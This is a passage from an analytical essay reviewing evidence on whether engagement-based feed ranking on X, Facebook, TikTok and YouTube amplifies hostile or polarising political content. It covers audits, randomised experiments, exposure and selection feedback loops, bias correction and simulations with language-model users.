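So Twitter's ranking did show people more hostile posts than a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed would have. The audit can't show which kind of reaction was responsible, because Twitter's model predicted ten at the time. Some of the extra hostility may also have come from accounts people didn't follow, because the ranked feed could include their tweets and the newest-first feed left them out.

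The participants felt worse about their out-group after reading the ranked feed's political tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. They answered questions about each tweet moments after reading it, so their answers are good evidence of an immediate reaction but don't show whether it lasts until the next day.

### The tweets people said they wanted

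The participants also said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they had rated. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. Twitter's own experiments found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A feed can evidently keep people on the platform longer while showing them political tweets they would rather not see.

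Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's out-group and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the out-group were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

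The small pool of tweets may have exaggerated this drawback. Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of the twenty tweets, so there may have been few polite ones by opponents to pick from. When the researchers instead broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

The exercise also showed a good deal of hostility towards the reader's own side in Twitter's ranked feed. Premise 1 doesn't explain this, since it is about people sharing what their own group likes. If an engagement model picks such attacks, the reader is presumably reacting to them without approving of them.

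### Replying to posts that clash with one's values

A later study of X suggests that the reaction may be replying. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 US users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much each of 19 basic values mattered to them, using a standard list from psychology that includes caring, tradition and achievement. A language model trained on human ratings judged which of these values each post expressed.

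The researchers then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed. They used only posts from accounts each participant followed, which isolates X's selection among those posts. The feed gave the biggest boost to posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules or the security of society. Posts that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature were less likely to appear.

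These results complicate an earlier suggestion in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) that engagement may favour individualistic values. Individualistic values had a small overall advantage in the newer study. But X boosted conservation, a collectivist cluster that includes tradition and security, about four times as much as openness to change, the only individualistic cluster it promoted.

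The researchers used a rank correlation to see whose values the feed matched. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose a user ranks five values, from most to least important, as caring, nature, security, tradition and achievement. If the feed gives the biggest boost to security, followed by achievement, nature, caring and tradition, the correlation is −0.2, which is close to the average for Democrats.

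| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| In posts that X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| In posts that X promoted (second study) | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| In posts that users reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| In posts that users liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| In posts that users replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The accounts people followed matched their values reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. The mismatch arose when X selected posts from those accounts. It was small for Republicans and disappeared in the second study, which the researchers had registered in advance, but it remained for Democrats. Participants underestimated the mismatch. Both Democrats and Republicans thought X was promoting posts in line with their values, though Democrats thought it did so only slightly.

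Likes and reposts went to posts that matched people's values, but replies largely did not. Some press accounts did not make this distinction. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper it covers does not support that for engagement in general, since replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions. The paper also measured values, not hostility. A calm post about tradition could clash with a reader's values, and an insult aimed at the reader's opponents might match them.

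A rare reaction can still supply a large share of a post's score if it has a large weight. Suppose the model's average predictions matched the mix of reactions in the study. With the 2023 weights, replies would have supplied about half of the combined score from likes, reposts and replies if the rest were all reposts, and two thirds if the rest were all likes. With the August 2026 weights, replies would supply 27% to 42%. Neither calculation uses the weights from autumn 2024, which X has not published.

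However, the evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people over 24 hours. If the 6.8% is a share of these, about 65 were replies, split between supporters of the two parties. The correlations for replies are also close to zero.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and that X then shows them more of those posts, though they say this still needs to be tested causally. A simpler possible explanation for the gap between the parties is that X promotes posts about tradition and security to everyone, and Republicans care more about those values. That would produce a gap even if nobody replied to anything. The researchers also found that the posts with the highest totals of likes, reposts and replies were closer to Republicans' values than to Democrats'.

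### Why reposts may be the wrong signal to study

Cascade studies such as Xia and colleagues' measure reposts, not replies. In Epstein and colleagues' study, though, reposts fitted people's values better than any other reaction did. If replies are what pulls the feed away from those values, a virality score misses the most important signal.

Suppose people repost a rallying post 2% of the time and reply to it 0.5% of the time, but repost a provocative post 0.5% of the time and reply to it 2% of the time. The rallying post is four times as viral. But under X's August weights, ignoring all other reactions, the rallying post scores 0.045 (0.020 for reposts plus 0.025 for replies) and the provocative post scores 0.105 (0.005 plus 0.100), so X would rank the provocative post higher.

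A post that people repost because it matches their values may still do harm, since it may also attack their opponents. That would fit the large increases in shares that Rathje and colleagues found for posts naming the other side. Premise 3 could therefore be true in two ways. Some polarising posts may do well because supporters repost them, and others because opponents reply to them. Research on retweets can detect the posts that supporters spread but may miss those that draw replies from opponents.

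### X's answer

In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepted that the algorithm had once favoured replies in this way but said it no longer did. He said the "reply predictor" had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke people into angry responses), because angry replies caused people to see more of it. X's remedy was a "15x boost" for friends' posts, introduced the month before. According to Bier, it reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, or roughly nine tenths.

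This is important evidence for premise 3, because Bier had access to the system and its data and blamed the same reaction that Epstein and colleagues had identified from about 65 replies. Bier's two figures are harder to accept.

The "15x" doesn't match the published code, where the boost quadruples the reply weight, from 5 to 20. Foreground Digital, a marketing agency, lists the same weights in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). According to Mick, the boosted weight was still 20 in December.

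The reporting and the code also differ on what the boost applies to. Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, reported on 14 July that the change gives people's replies more prominence under their friends' posts. In the August code, the bonus goes to the friends' original posts instead.

Either way, the bonus doesn't change the score of a stranger's provocative post. Suppose X is ranking two posts for a viewer, one by a friend and a provocative one by a stranger. The viewer has a 4% chance of liking each post and a 0.5% chance of reposting it, but a 0.4% chance of replying to the friend's and a 1.5% chance of replying to the stranger's. Before the change, the friend's post scores 0.045. The stranger's scores 0.075, after X's 25% reduction for accounts the viewer doesn't follow. The bonus raises the friend's post to 0.105, ahead of the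 stranger's, which stays at 0.075.

That makes a tenfold reduction surprising. When friends' posts move up, the lowest-scoring posts drop out of the feed, and a post that many people want to answer is unlikely to be among them. *twitter thoughts for you* gives one user's count from around the time of the change. Posts from accounts the user followed rose from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items, so the share from everyone else fell by about a seventh, from 73% to 63%. One person's feed may not be typical, and the count did not measure ragebait. But if other feeds changed by a similar amount, a tenfold reduction in ragebait would require the new ranking to remove it far more often than other posts.

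X may have changed other parts of the system at the same time, or counted only ragebait near the top of the feed. Bier's comment included no definition or data. Epstein and colleagues can't settle the matter either, because they collected their data almost two years before the change.

### Favouring a party and favouring hostility

Some of the best-known audits examine political lean, which is a separate question from hostility. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on newest-first order. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* to measure how much ranking increased the reach of tweets by elected politicians in seven countries.

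In six of the seven countries, ranking boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, it raised the reach of Conservatives' tweets by 167% and of Liberals' tweets by 43%. Twitter's ranking also favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States. But the researchers found no evidence that it amplified far-left or far-right groups more than moderate ones.

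This last result doesn't necessarily conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranking favours partisan tweets. Huszár and colleagues classified politicians by party, while Milli and colleagues had people rate individual tweets, and a politician's party doesn't determine whether a given tweet is angry or mundane. Twitter also changed its model repeatedly between the two studies.

In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) examined whether engagement could explain a partisan skew on TikTok. They created accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia, trained each one by having it watch videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. In 323 experiments over about six months, the accounts watched some 394,000 videos. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations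 that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing side than Republican accounts did.

The skew came mostly from videos attacking the other party, and it remained after the researchers controlled for each video's likes, views, shares and comments, and for its channel's follower count. This rules out a simple explanation based on popularity, but not one based on predicted engagement. Likes and views are totals across all viewers, whereas a recommender predicts how one viewer will react to one video. It may also predict how long that viewer will keep watching, which the public totals do not show.

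### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta and academic researchers together ran the largest experiments on premise 5 during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen users to newest-first feeds from late September to late December. The study included more than 23,000 people on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram.

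With the new feeds, users spent less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in affective polarisation, in how far apart people's views on political issues were, or in other important attitudes.

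In a second experiment, especially relevant to cascades, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events by the end. Even if reshared posts are the ones most likely to bind a group together, removing them from individual users' feeds had no detectable effect on those users' political polarisation, including how they felt about the other side.

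In a third experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut how much content Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports no measurable effect on several attitudes, including affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own side than towards the other.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later questioned the timing of the newest-first experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, they pointed out that Meta made emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced the misinformation seen by the comparison group, which used the ranked feed. For roughly half its length, the experiment was therefore comparing newest-first feeds with an unusually cautious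 version of Facebook's algorithm.

The objection is strongest against the finding that newest-first feeds contained more untrustworthy content, which readers might take as evidence that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the finding on attitudes, because nobody has shown that the normal ranking would have produced a different result. But the experiment can't rule that out, and people's feelings about the parties may have been hard to change anyway in the last weeks of a bitter presidential campaign.

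### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the participants in the Meta experiments had been using ranked feeds beforehand. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could also test the effect of turning ranking on, because X lets people choose between a ranked and a newest-first feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes their seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 active US users in 2023. They recorded which feed each person was already using, then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds. Some people therefore switched from newest-first to ranked, some switched the other way and the rest kept the feed they had.

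Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the newest-first feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration. They were 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation or which party people said they supported.

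The researchers explain the asymmetry through the accounts people follow. According to Nature Asia (2026), the algorithm showed people more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets, and they became more likely to follow conservative activists. Someone who later returns to newest-first order will still see posts from those accounts. The explanation is plausible, but the people who switched the algorithm off were a different group from those who switched it on. They had been using the ranked feed before the study began, perhaps for years, and may have differed from people who had chosen the newest-first feed.

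A move to the right also doesn't necessarily polarise people. If everyone moves by the same amount, the distance between their opinions stays the same. The gap between Republicans and Democrats would widen if Republicans moved further and narrow if Democrats did. Gauthier and colleagues have shown that engagement ranking can influence political opinions, but premise 5 is the more specific claim that polarising content drives people apart.

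### Changing only the hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested that claim more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They ran ten-day experiments with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension sent the posts in each user's feed to a language model, which checked them for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or contempt for people in the other party. Before the user saw the feed, the extension moved hostile posts down in one experiment and made them more prominent in the other.

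People rated how warmly they felt about the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about the same amount. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans. The researchers compare this change to about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States.

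The two results went in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the hostile posts were responsible. But the experiment was short and had a modest number of participants, and it didn't show how long the change lasts.

Platforms may not lose likes and shares by moving hostile posts down the feed. Milli and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of the work, doing so did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts. People may have liked and shared other posts instead. The finding does not cover replies, the reaction that Bier blamed for ragebait.

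### How all the results can be true

The Meta researchers and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation when they changed whole feeds, but Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect when they changed only the hostile posts. A newest-first feed alters many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people less incivility, which might have made them warmer towards the other side, but also more posts about politics and from untrustworthy sources, which might have made them colder.

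A small change to the feed may also have an effect too small for an experiment to detect. Suppose that removing almost all hostile posts makes people two points warmer, and that newest-first order removes only a quarter of them. If the effect is proportional, switching to newest-first order would make people half a point warmer. With 5,000 people in each group and ratings that have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error is about one point in either direction, so the experiment would usually miss the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers can make the estimate more precise, but half a point would still be hard to detect.

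The researchers also measured different outcomes. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in policy priorities and views of current events, which could easily depend on the topics a feed covers and the activists people discover through it. People can become more worried about crime without disliking Democrats more. Piccardi and colleagues changed how much contempt for the opposing party appeared in people's feeds, then asked them how they felt about that party, so the treatment closely matched the measure.

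Timing explains less than it might seem to. Feelings that fade quickly would appear in Milli and colleagues' ratings, which people gave immediately after each tweet, and perhaps in a ten-day experiment. But people in the Meta experiments were still using the altered feeds near the end of the three months, so a short-lived effect could recur every day. However, the effect could shrink even while the treatment continues if people gradually get used to a different level of hostility.

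Together, the experiments support a modest version of premise 5. Hostile posts can make people feel somewhat colder towards their opponents, at least for a while, but engagement ranking as a whole has not measurably raised affective polarisation among the people studied. There is much less evidence about polarising content that isn't hostile. Piccardi and colleagues' filter would probably not have moved the Alberta march video, and none of these experiments tested whether such videos repel the opposing side.

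These experiments also changed the feeds of relatively few people. Politicians, journalists and other users could keep writing for the usual ranking, and people on newest-first feeds still read their posts. If engagement ranking makes everyone's posts more hostile, switching one person's feed will show only part of its effect, because the posts in the newest-first feed will be more hostile too.

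## Two feedback loops, and which one a virality measure removes

Premise 4 is that retraining a feed on its own results makes it favour polarising content more. Two loops could be at work, and they are easy to confuse because both make popular items more popular. In the exposure loop, the feed shows an item more because it has more reactions, and the item then gets more reactions because it is shown more, whatever its virality. In the selection loop, the feed shows more of the items that get more reactions per exposure, so items of that kind become a larger share of what people see and post.

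### Luck that compounds

An example with made-up numbers shows the exposure loop. Posts A and B are equally viral, because 5% of the people who see each post share it. A platform shows each post to 100 people, then ranks the two by share count. The post with more shares gets a top slot that 900 people see in each round, and the other gets a lower slot that 100 people see. In the trial, A gets seven shares and B gets four by chance. If exactly 5% of viewers share each post after that, A gains 45 shares a round and B gains five.

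| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the trial | 7 | 4 |
| Total shares after two more rounds | 97 | 14 |
| Total exposures | 1,900 | 300 |
| Shares per exposure | 5.1% | 4.7% |

A ends up with almost seven times as many shares as B because it led by three in the trial. Another trial could just as easily have put B ahead, and the posts would tie in only about one trial in eight. Dividing shares by exposures shows that the posts are about equally shareable. The virality score that Xia and colleagues used on climate tweets makes this correction, and so does a model that learns reaction rates from logged exposures, as long as popularity does not influence the result in some other way.

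One such route is a post's position on the screen. Suppose everyone reads the post in the top slot but only half the people read the one in the tenth. If 5% of each post's readers share it, the log will show a share rate of 5% for the top post and 2.5% for the tenth. A model that treats both slots as equal exposures will keep ranking the tenth post low, which continues the loop.

### A real advantage that compounds

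In the selection loop, the posts really do differ. Suppose people react to 6% of the posts they see of one kind and 5% of the other. These numbers are illustrative too. As in the earlier example of two kinds of post, exposures start out even and then follow the last round's reactions. Out of the first 1,000 exposures, the first kind gets 30 reactions and the second 25, so the first kind gets 30/55 of the next round, or about 55%. The ratio between the two kinds' exposures grows by the same factor each time:

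exposure ratio after n rounds = (6/5)^n

The first kind has 71% of exposures after five rounds and 86% after ten. This result doesn't depend on early chance events, so running the process again would produce much the same outcome.

This depends on the reaction rates staying fixed. If people tire of the first kind as it becomes more common, the loop can stop by itself. Suppose its reaction rate drops by 0.04 percentage points for every percentage point of exposure it gains. The rate will reach 5% when the first kind has 75% of exposures, and the first kind will then stop gaining exposure.

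### What dividing by exposure leaves in place

Suppose the platform replaces its reaction counts with perfect estimates of reactions per exposure. Posts A and B get the same score, which ends the exposure loop between them. The two kinds of post still score 6% and 5%, because those are their true rates. If polarising content is more viral, a better estimate of virality still favours it, and reflects its advantage more accurately.

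Errors in the estimates give the less viral kind some protection. If a platform has shown one post of each kind to 1,000 people, the less viral post will have the higher estimate by chance about 15% of the time. With 10,000 people per post, this falls to about 0.1%.

The result also depends on how the platform uses its estimates. For a viewer with predicted rates of 6% and 5%, dividing exposures in proportion to the rates would give the first kind about 55% in every round, with no build-up. But feeds usually put the highest score first, so the first kind could take every slot immediately if there were enough posts of that kind. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* similarly argues that ranking in general can turn small differences in score into large differences in visibility, even when the predictions are perfectly accurate.

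This makes premise 4 harder to defend than it first appears. If the model is already accurate, and the available posts and people's tastes stay the same, another round of training changes nothing. The tilt grows only if the model is still learning the difference between the two kinds of post, people are posting more of what does well, or viewers are developing a taste for it.

### How engineers correct a biased log

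Engineers have their own reason to remove the exposure loop, since a model that treats exposure as appeal makes worse predictions. When a log contains no reaction from a person to an item, the person may have disliked the item or never seen it.

One remedy is inverse-propensity weighting, which gives more weight to records that were less likely to enter the log. Suppose a platform has 1,000 activists and 1,000 other users, and wants to know what share of all its users would react to a march video. Its feed had a 90% chance of showing the video to each activist and a 10% chance of showing it to each other user. Of the 900 activists who saw it, 90 reacted, and so did two of the 100 others. The raw rate is 92 out of 1,000, or 9.2%.

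To correct this, engineers weight each record by 1 divided by its chance of being in the log. The 90 activist reactions count as 90/0.9 = 100, and the other 2 reactions count as 2/0.1 = 20. Each group's exposures become 1,000. The corrected rate is 120 out of 2,000, or 6%, the rate the platform should expect if it shows the video to everyone.

The corrected figure can be unstable because a few records may carry a lot of weight. If four of the other users had reacted instead of two, the estimate would have been 7%. Weighting also can't help with posts that the feed never shows to some group, since there are no records to weight. Platforms therefore also use exploration, deliberately showing people some items whose appeal is still uncertain.

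X's trial exposure for little-seen posts is an example. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an optional version of it that is switched off in the August code. For each candidate post, the system draws a possible like rate at random from a range based on the data so far, then promotes the post with the highest draw. A post that only 20 people have seen could have almost any like rate, so the system will sometimes draw a high one and give the post a trial, but a post that 900 people have seen and hardly anyone has liked will almost never get one.

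Both methods weaken the exposure loop, because they stop an unlucky start from determining how widely a post is shown. They don't weaken the selection loop. In the example, activists react to the march video 10% of the time and other users 2% of the time, so a personalised feed with accurate estimates will keep showing it mostly to activists. Exploration could even help an insulting post from an unknown account, which would no longer need a lucky start to reach the people likely to react to it.

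### What people learn to post

The selection loop can also change which posts people write. If people copied each kind of post in proportion to the reactions it drew, the example with rates of 6% and 5% would apply to what they write as well as what they see. After ten rounds of copying, 86% of new posts would be of the first kind, and correcting the log would not change that share.

Clementson argues that if people who post learn what spreads, the harm could be serious even where experiments find little short-term persuasion. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues found evidence of such learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). Twitter users who received more positive feedback for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later. People in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, were less sensitive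 to this feedback, so the learning may slow down where it has gone furthest.

People may also imitate what they read, even if nobody rewards them for it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users, those users' own posts became less toxic. This is good evidence for one step of a supply loop, but it doesn't show how large the effect is across a whole platform.

*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens when creators and viewers both adapt. Creators move towards the opinions of their audience, and viewers move towards the opinions of their friends and of the creators they watch. Everyone also stays partly attached to their original opinion. A recommender that always offers the closest match makes the creators form clusters. One that also uses the opinions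 in a viewer's wider social circle produces fewer clusters, but its recommendations suit the viewer less well.

Clustering in this model means that opinions fall into distinct groups, which may not be far apart. With a single topic, each new opinion is an average of existing and original ones, so nobody can become more extreme than the most extreme person at the start. The model could explain why creators would sort themselves into camps, but not why those camps would become more extreme or more hostile.

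### Whether viewers' tastes follow

The other slow route is through changes in what viewers want. If watching partisan videos makes people want more of them, the log will record stronger reactions each time, and even a perfectly accurate model will keep raising its predictions.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), automated accounts copied the viewing of 125 real users, most of whom had watched far-right news. For each user, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history. One then watched the user's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the user had. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content, and the recommended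 videos did not become steadily more partisan.

In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to watching moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

These results are evidence against a strong personal loop on YouTube, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. But the automated accounts had no tastes for recommendations to change. The real users' choices may also have reflected earlier recommendations, so the comparison doesn't show what those people would have watched if YouTube had never recommended anything.

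Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on people in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants got four recommendations, three of which took the same side as that video. The others got two for each side.

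The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The proportion of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But their opinions barely moved. The slant significantly affected policy opinions in only one experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. The fourth experiment used sequences of increasingly extreme videos, and the researchers report only minimal shifts overall. But sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the study is limited evidence about tastes that form over months.

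A short study might miss polarisation that develops later, as a simulation in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) suggests. Its 500 users adjust their opinions towards posts they roughly agree with and ignore the rest. They also sometimes unfollow an account they disagree with and follow the author of a recommended post instead. When the recommender picks the posts closest to each user's opinion, the network splits into camps before opinions move apart. Polarisation arrives later than with a recommender that uses shared connections, but it ends up stronger. A study that stopped before opinions moved apart would detect a change in whom people follow but little change in what they think. However, this sequence follows from the model's rules, and real people do not always ignore posts they disagree with.

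### What models assume about engagement

Mathematical models of these loops depend heavily on their assumptions about who reacts to what. In the model by Germano and colleagues, people with extreme views are more inclined to like and share posts than moderates are. In the simplest version, someone at the centre never likes or shares anything, while someone one standard deviation away is willing to 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away 86% of the time. Because people like and share only posts close to their own views, giving likes and shares more weight in the ranking helps posts that suit extreme users. Personalising the ranking makes the polarisation worse.

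Germano and colleagues also looked for this effect in surveys from Italy and the United States. They compared people who used Facebook, or who formed their opinions online, with people who didn't, before and after Facebook gave more weight to social reactions in 2018. The results suggest that the change increased ideological extremism and affective polarisation. Unlike experiments on individual feeds, this comparison can detect effects of changing the ranking for everyone. But other events in those years may have affected the two groups differently.

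Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, build in a stronger incentive. They represent opinions as numbers on either side of zero and measure engagement by multiplying a viewer's opinion by the stance of the recommended post. A viewer at 0.9 who sees a post at 0.9 contributes 0.81, while a viewer at 0.1 who sees a perfectly matched post contributes only 0.01. The system therefore gains by moving people away from the centre. If the penalties for polarisation and other side effects are too small, opinions can become unstable. In a simple case of their safety condition, doubling the weight on engagement requires those penalties to be about four times as large.

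Both models treat likes, shares or engagement as signs of agreement. That assumption fits much of what Epstein and colleagues found about likes and reposts on X, but it leaves out the angry replies that Bier blamed for ragebait. A model that included them might produce a different kind of polarisation, with people seeing more of what they dislike.

### Simulated users who can read and write

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that play the users. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 people discussing remote work. In each of 200 steps, one user wrote a post, and everyone who received it could change their opinion. The researchers compared a network without recommendations with four recommenders. Two added new connections at the start, and two showed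 each post to a few extra people. Some recommenders chose people only by shared connections, while others also considered how close their opinions were.

The researchers measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if half the users are at each extreme. Polarisation averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. But the recommenders also delivered more posts. When they stopped each simulation at the same total number of exposures, the differences shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08, so some of the original effect apparently came from users reading more posts, regardless of whom the recommender had matched them with. The remaining differences are uncertain because polarisation varied between the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.17.

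The simulation also has no engagement training. Its users never like or reshare posts and don't remember earlier ones, so neither the exposure loop nor the selection loop can operate. Some of the polarisation may come from the language models themselves. Depending on the model, 18% to 23% of simulated users became more extreme after reading a more moderate post from their own side, and 27% to 40% moved further away after reading one from the other side.

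There is some evidence that such simulations can predict human behaviour. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of increasing engagement with verified news. Adding news posts to the simulated users' feeds had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study with human participants. That supports using simulations to choose which interventions to test on people, but it doesn't show that simulations correctly predict changes in political opinion.

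*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) comes closer to separating the two loops. It simulated 500 users with profiles from a US election survey, who could post, repost and follow one another. Each timeline contained five posts from followed accounts and five popular posts from other accounts. The users mostly followed people from their own party, and a tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.09.

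Half of each timeline on this basic platform favoured posts with many reposts, although the researchers describe the platform as having no recommendation algorithm. Their newest-first version is therefore a better test of what happens without engagement ranking. That version greatly reduced the inequality between posts, and the most-reposted post averaged 57 reposts instead of 243. But users still mostly followed people from their own party, and the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

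Removing the exposure loop while leaving people's preferences alone should have roughly this effect. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more in a neutral feed. Alternatively, luck may have had less influence on who became popular, so the simulated users' preference for partisan accounts showed up more clearly. Either way, the result counts against blaming engagement training for all of the sorting, although the language models may have made their characters too partisan.

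Of the six changes Larooij and Törnberg tried, only one substantially weakened the link between partisanship and influence. It ranked strangers' posts by signs of empathy and reasoning instead of by reposts. It also modestly increased connections between the parties, but concentrated attention on a small set of high-scoring posts.

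## Where retweet evidence fails to match a deployed feed

A virality score corrects for popularity only if researchers know how many people saw each post. Xia and colleagues used follower links and Twitter's display rules to infer who saw the climate tweets. But Twitter had been ranking its feed since 2016, three years before they collected their data, so many followers probably never saw a given tweet.

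### When the ranker chooses the audience

Suppose two authors each have 10,000 followers, and 1% of the people who see either author's tweet share it. The ranker shows one tweet to twice as many followers as the other. Researchers who know only the follower links and the shares will divide by 10,000 in both cases. (The example assumes equally active followers and ignores any further spread through retweets.)

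| | Tweet A | Tweet B |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Followers who saw the tweet | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Shares | 60 | 30 |
| True sharing rate | 1% | 1% |
| Estimated sharing rate | 0.6% | 0.3% |

A tweet's estimated retweet rate equals its true rate multiplied by the fraction of followers who saw it. If the ranker shows tweet A to twice as large a fraction of followers as tweet B, A appears twice as viral even when their true rates are equal. If that fraction were the same for every tweet, all the estimates would be too low, but their order would be right.

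A ranker that predicts shares well will exaggerate real differences. If tweet A's true rate were 2%, its 6,000 viewers would share it 120 times, giving an estimated rate of 1.2%. It would then look four times as viral as tweet B, though it was only twice as viral.

A small ranking bias could produce the climate results. Activists' tweets about the strength of their movement scored 12.3% higher than their other tweets. Twitter could have caused the whole difference by showing movement tweets to 56% of followers and other tweets to 50%. Comparing tweets by the same author removes any boost that the ranker gives to everything the author posts, but not a boost for one kind of tweet. Conversely, if Twitter was demoting rude tweets in 2019, sceptics' appetite for incivility was stronger than the 16.2% estimate suggests.

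Counting real views would not fully solve the problem, because the ranker also chooses which followers see a tweet. Suppose 2,000 of an author's 10,000 followers are keen and would share the tweet 4% of the time if shown it, while the other 8,000 would share it 0.25% of the time. The average rate across all followers is 1%. If the ranker shows the tweet only to the keen followers, the log will contain 80 shares from 2,000 views, a rate of 4%. Dividing by all 10,000 followers is a cruder method, but in this example it gives 0.8%, which is closer to the average.

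### Viewers who don't follow the author

X's For You feed now has two sources of posts, one of which is recommendations from accounts the user doesn't follow. Follower links can't account for these recommendations, and the introduction to the company's code doesn't give their share of the feed.

Suppose 10,000 followers see a post and 100 share it, while X also shows it to 20,000 strangers and another 100 of them share it. The true share rate is 200 out of 30,000, or 0.67%. Dividing all the shares by the number of followers gives 2%, which is three times too high. Counting only the followers' shares gives 1%, which is correct for followers but leaves out two thirds of the audience. The first method makes any widely recommended post look more viral than it is, so it again attributes the effect of the ranking to people's willingness to share.

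### One reaction and one number per group

X predicts other reactions besides reposts, so a score based only on reposts will underrate posts that succeed through those other reactions, such as provocative posts that draw replies.

A single score per group also hides differences within the group. For example, activists might share each of two posts 2% of the time on average. Every activist has a 2% chance of sharing the first, while a tenth of activists have a 20% chance of sharing the second and the rest never share it. The posts have the same virality, but a feed that scores each viewer separately can show the second mainly to the activists likely to share it. A group average therefore understates how well niche content can do in a personalised feed.

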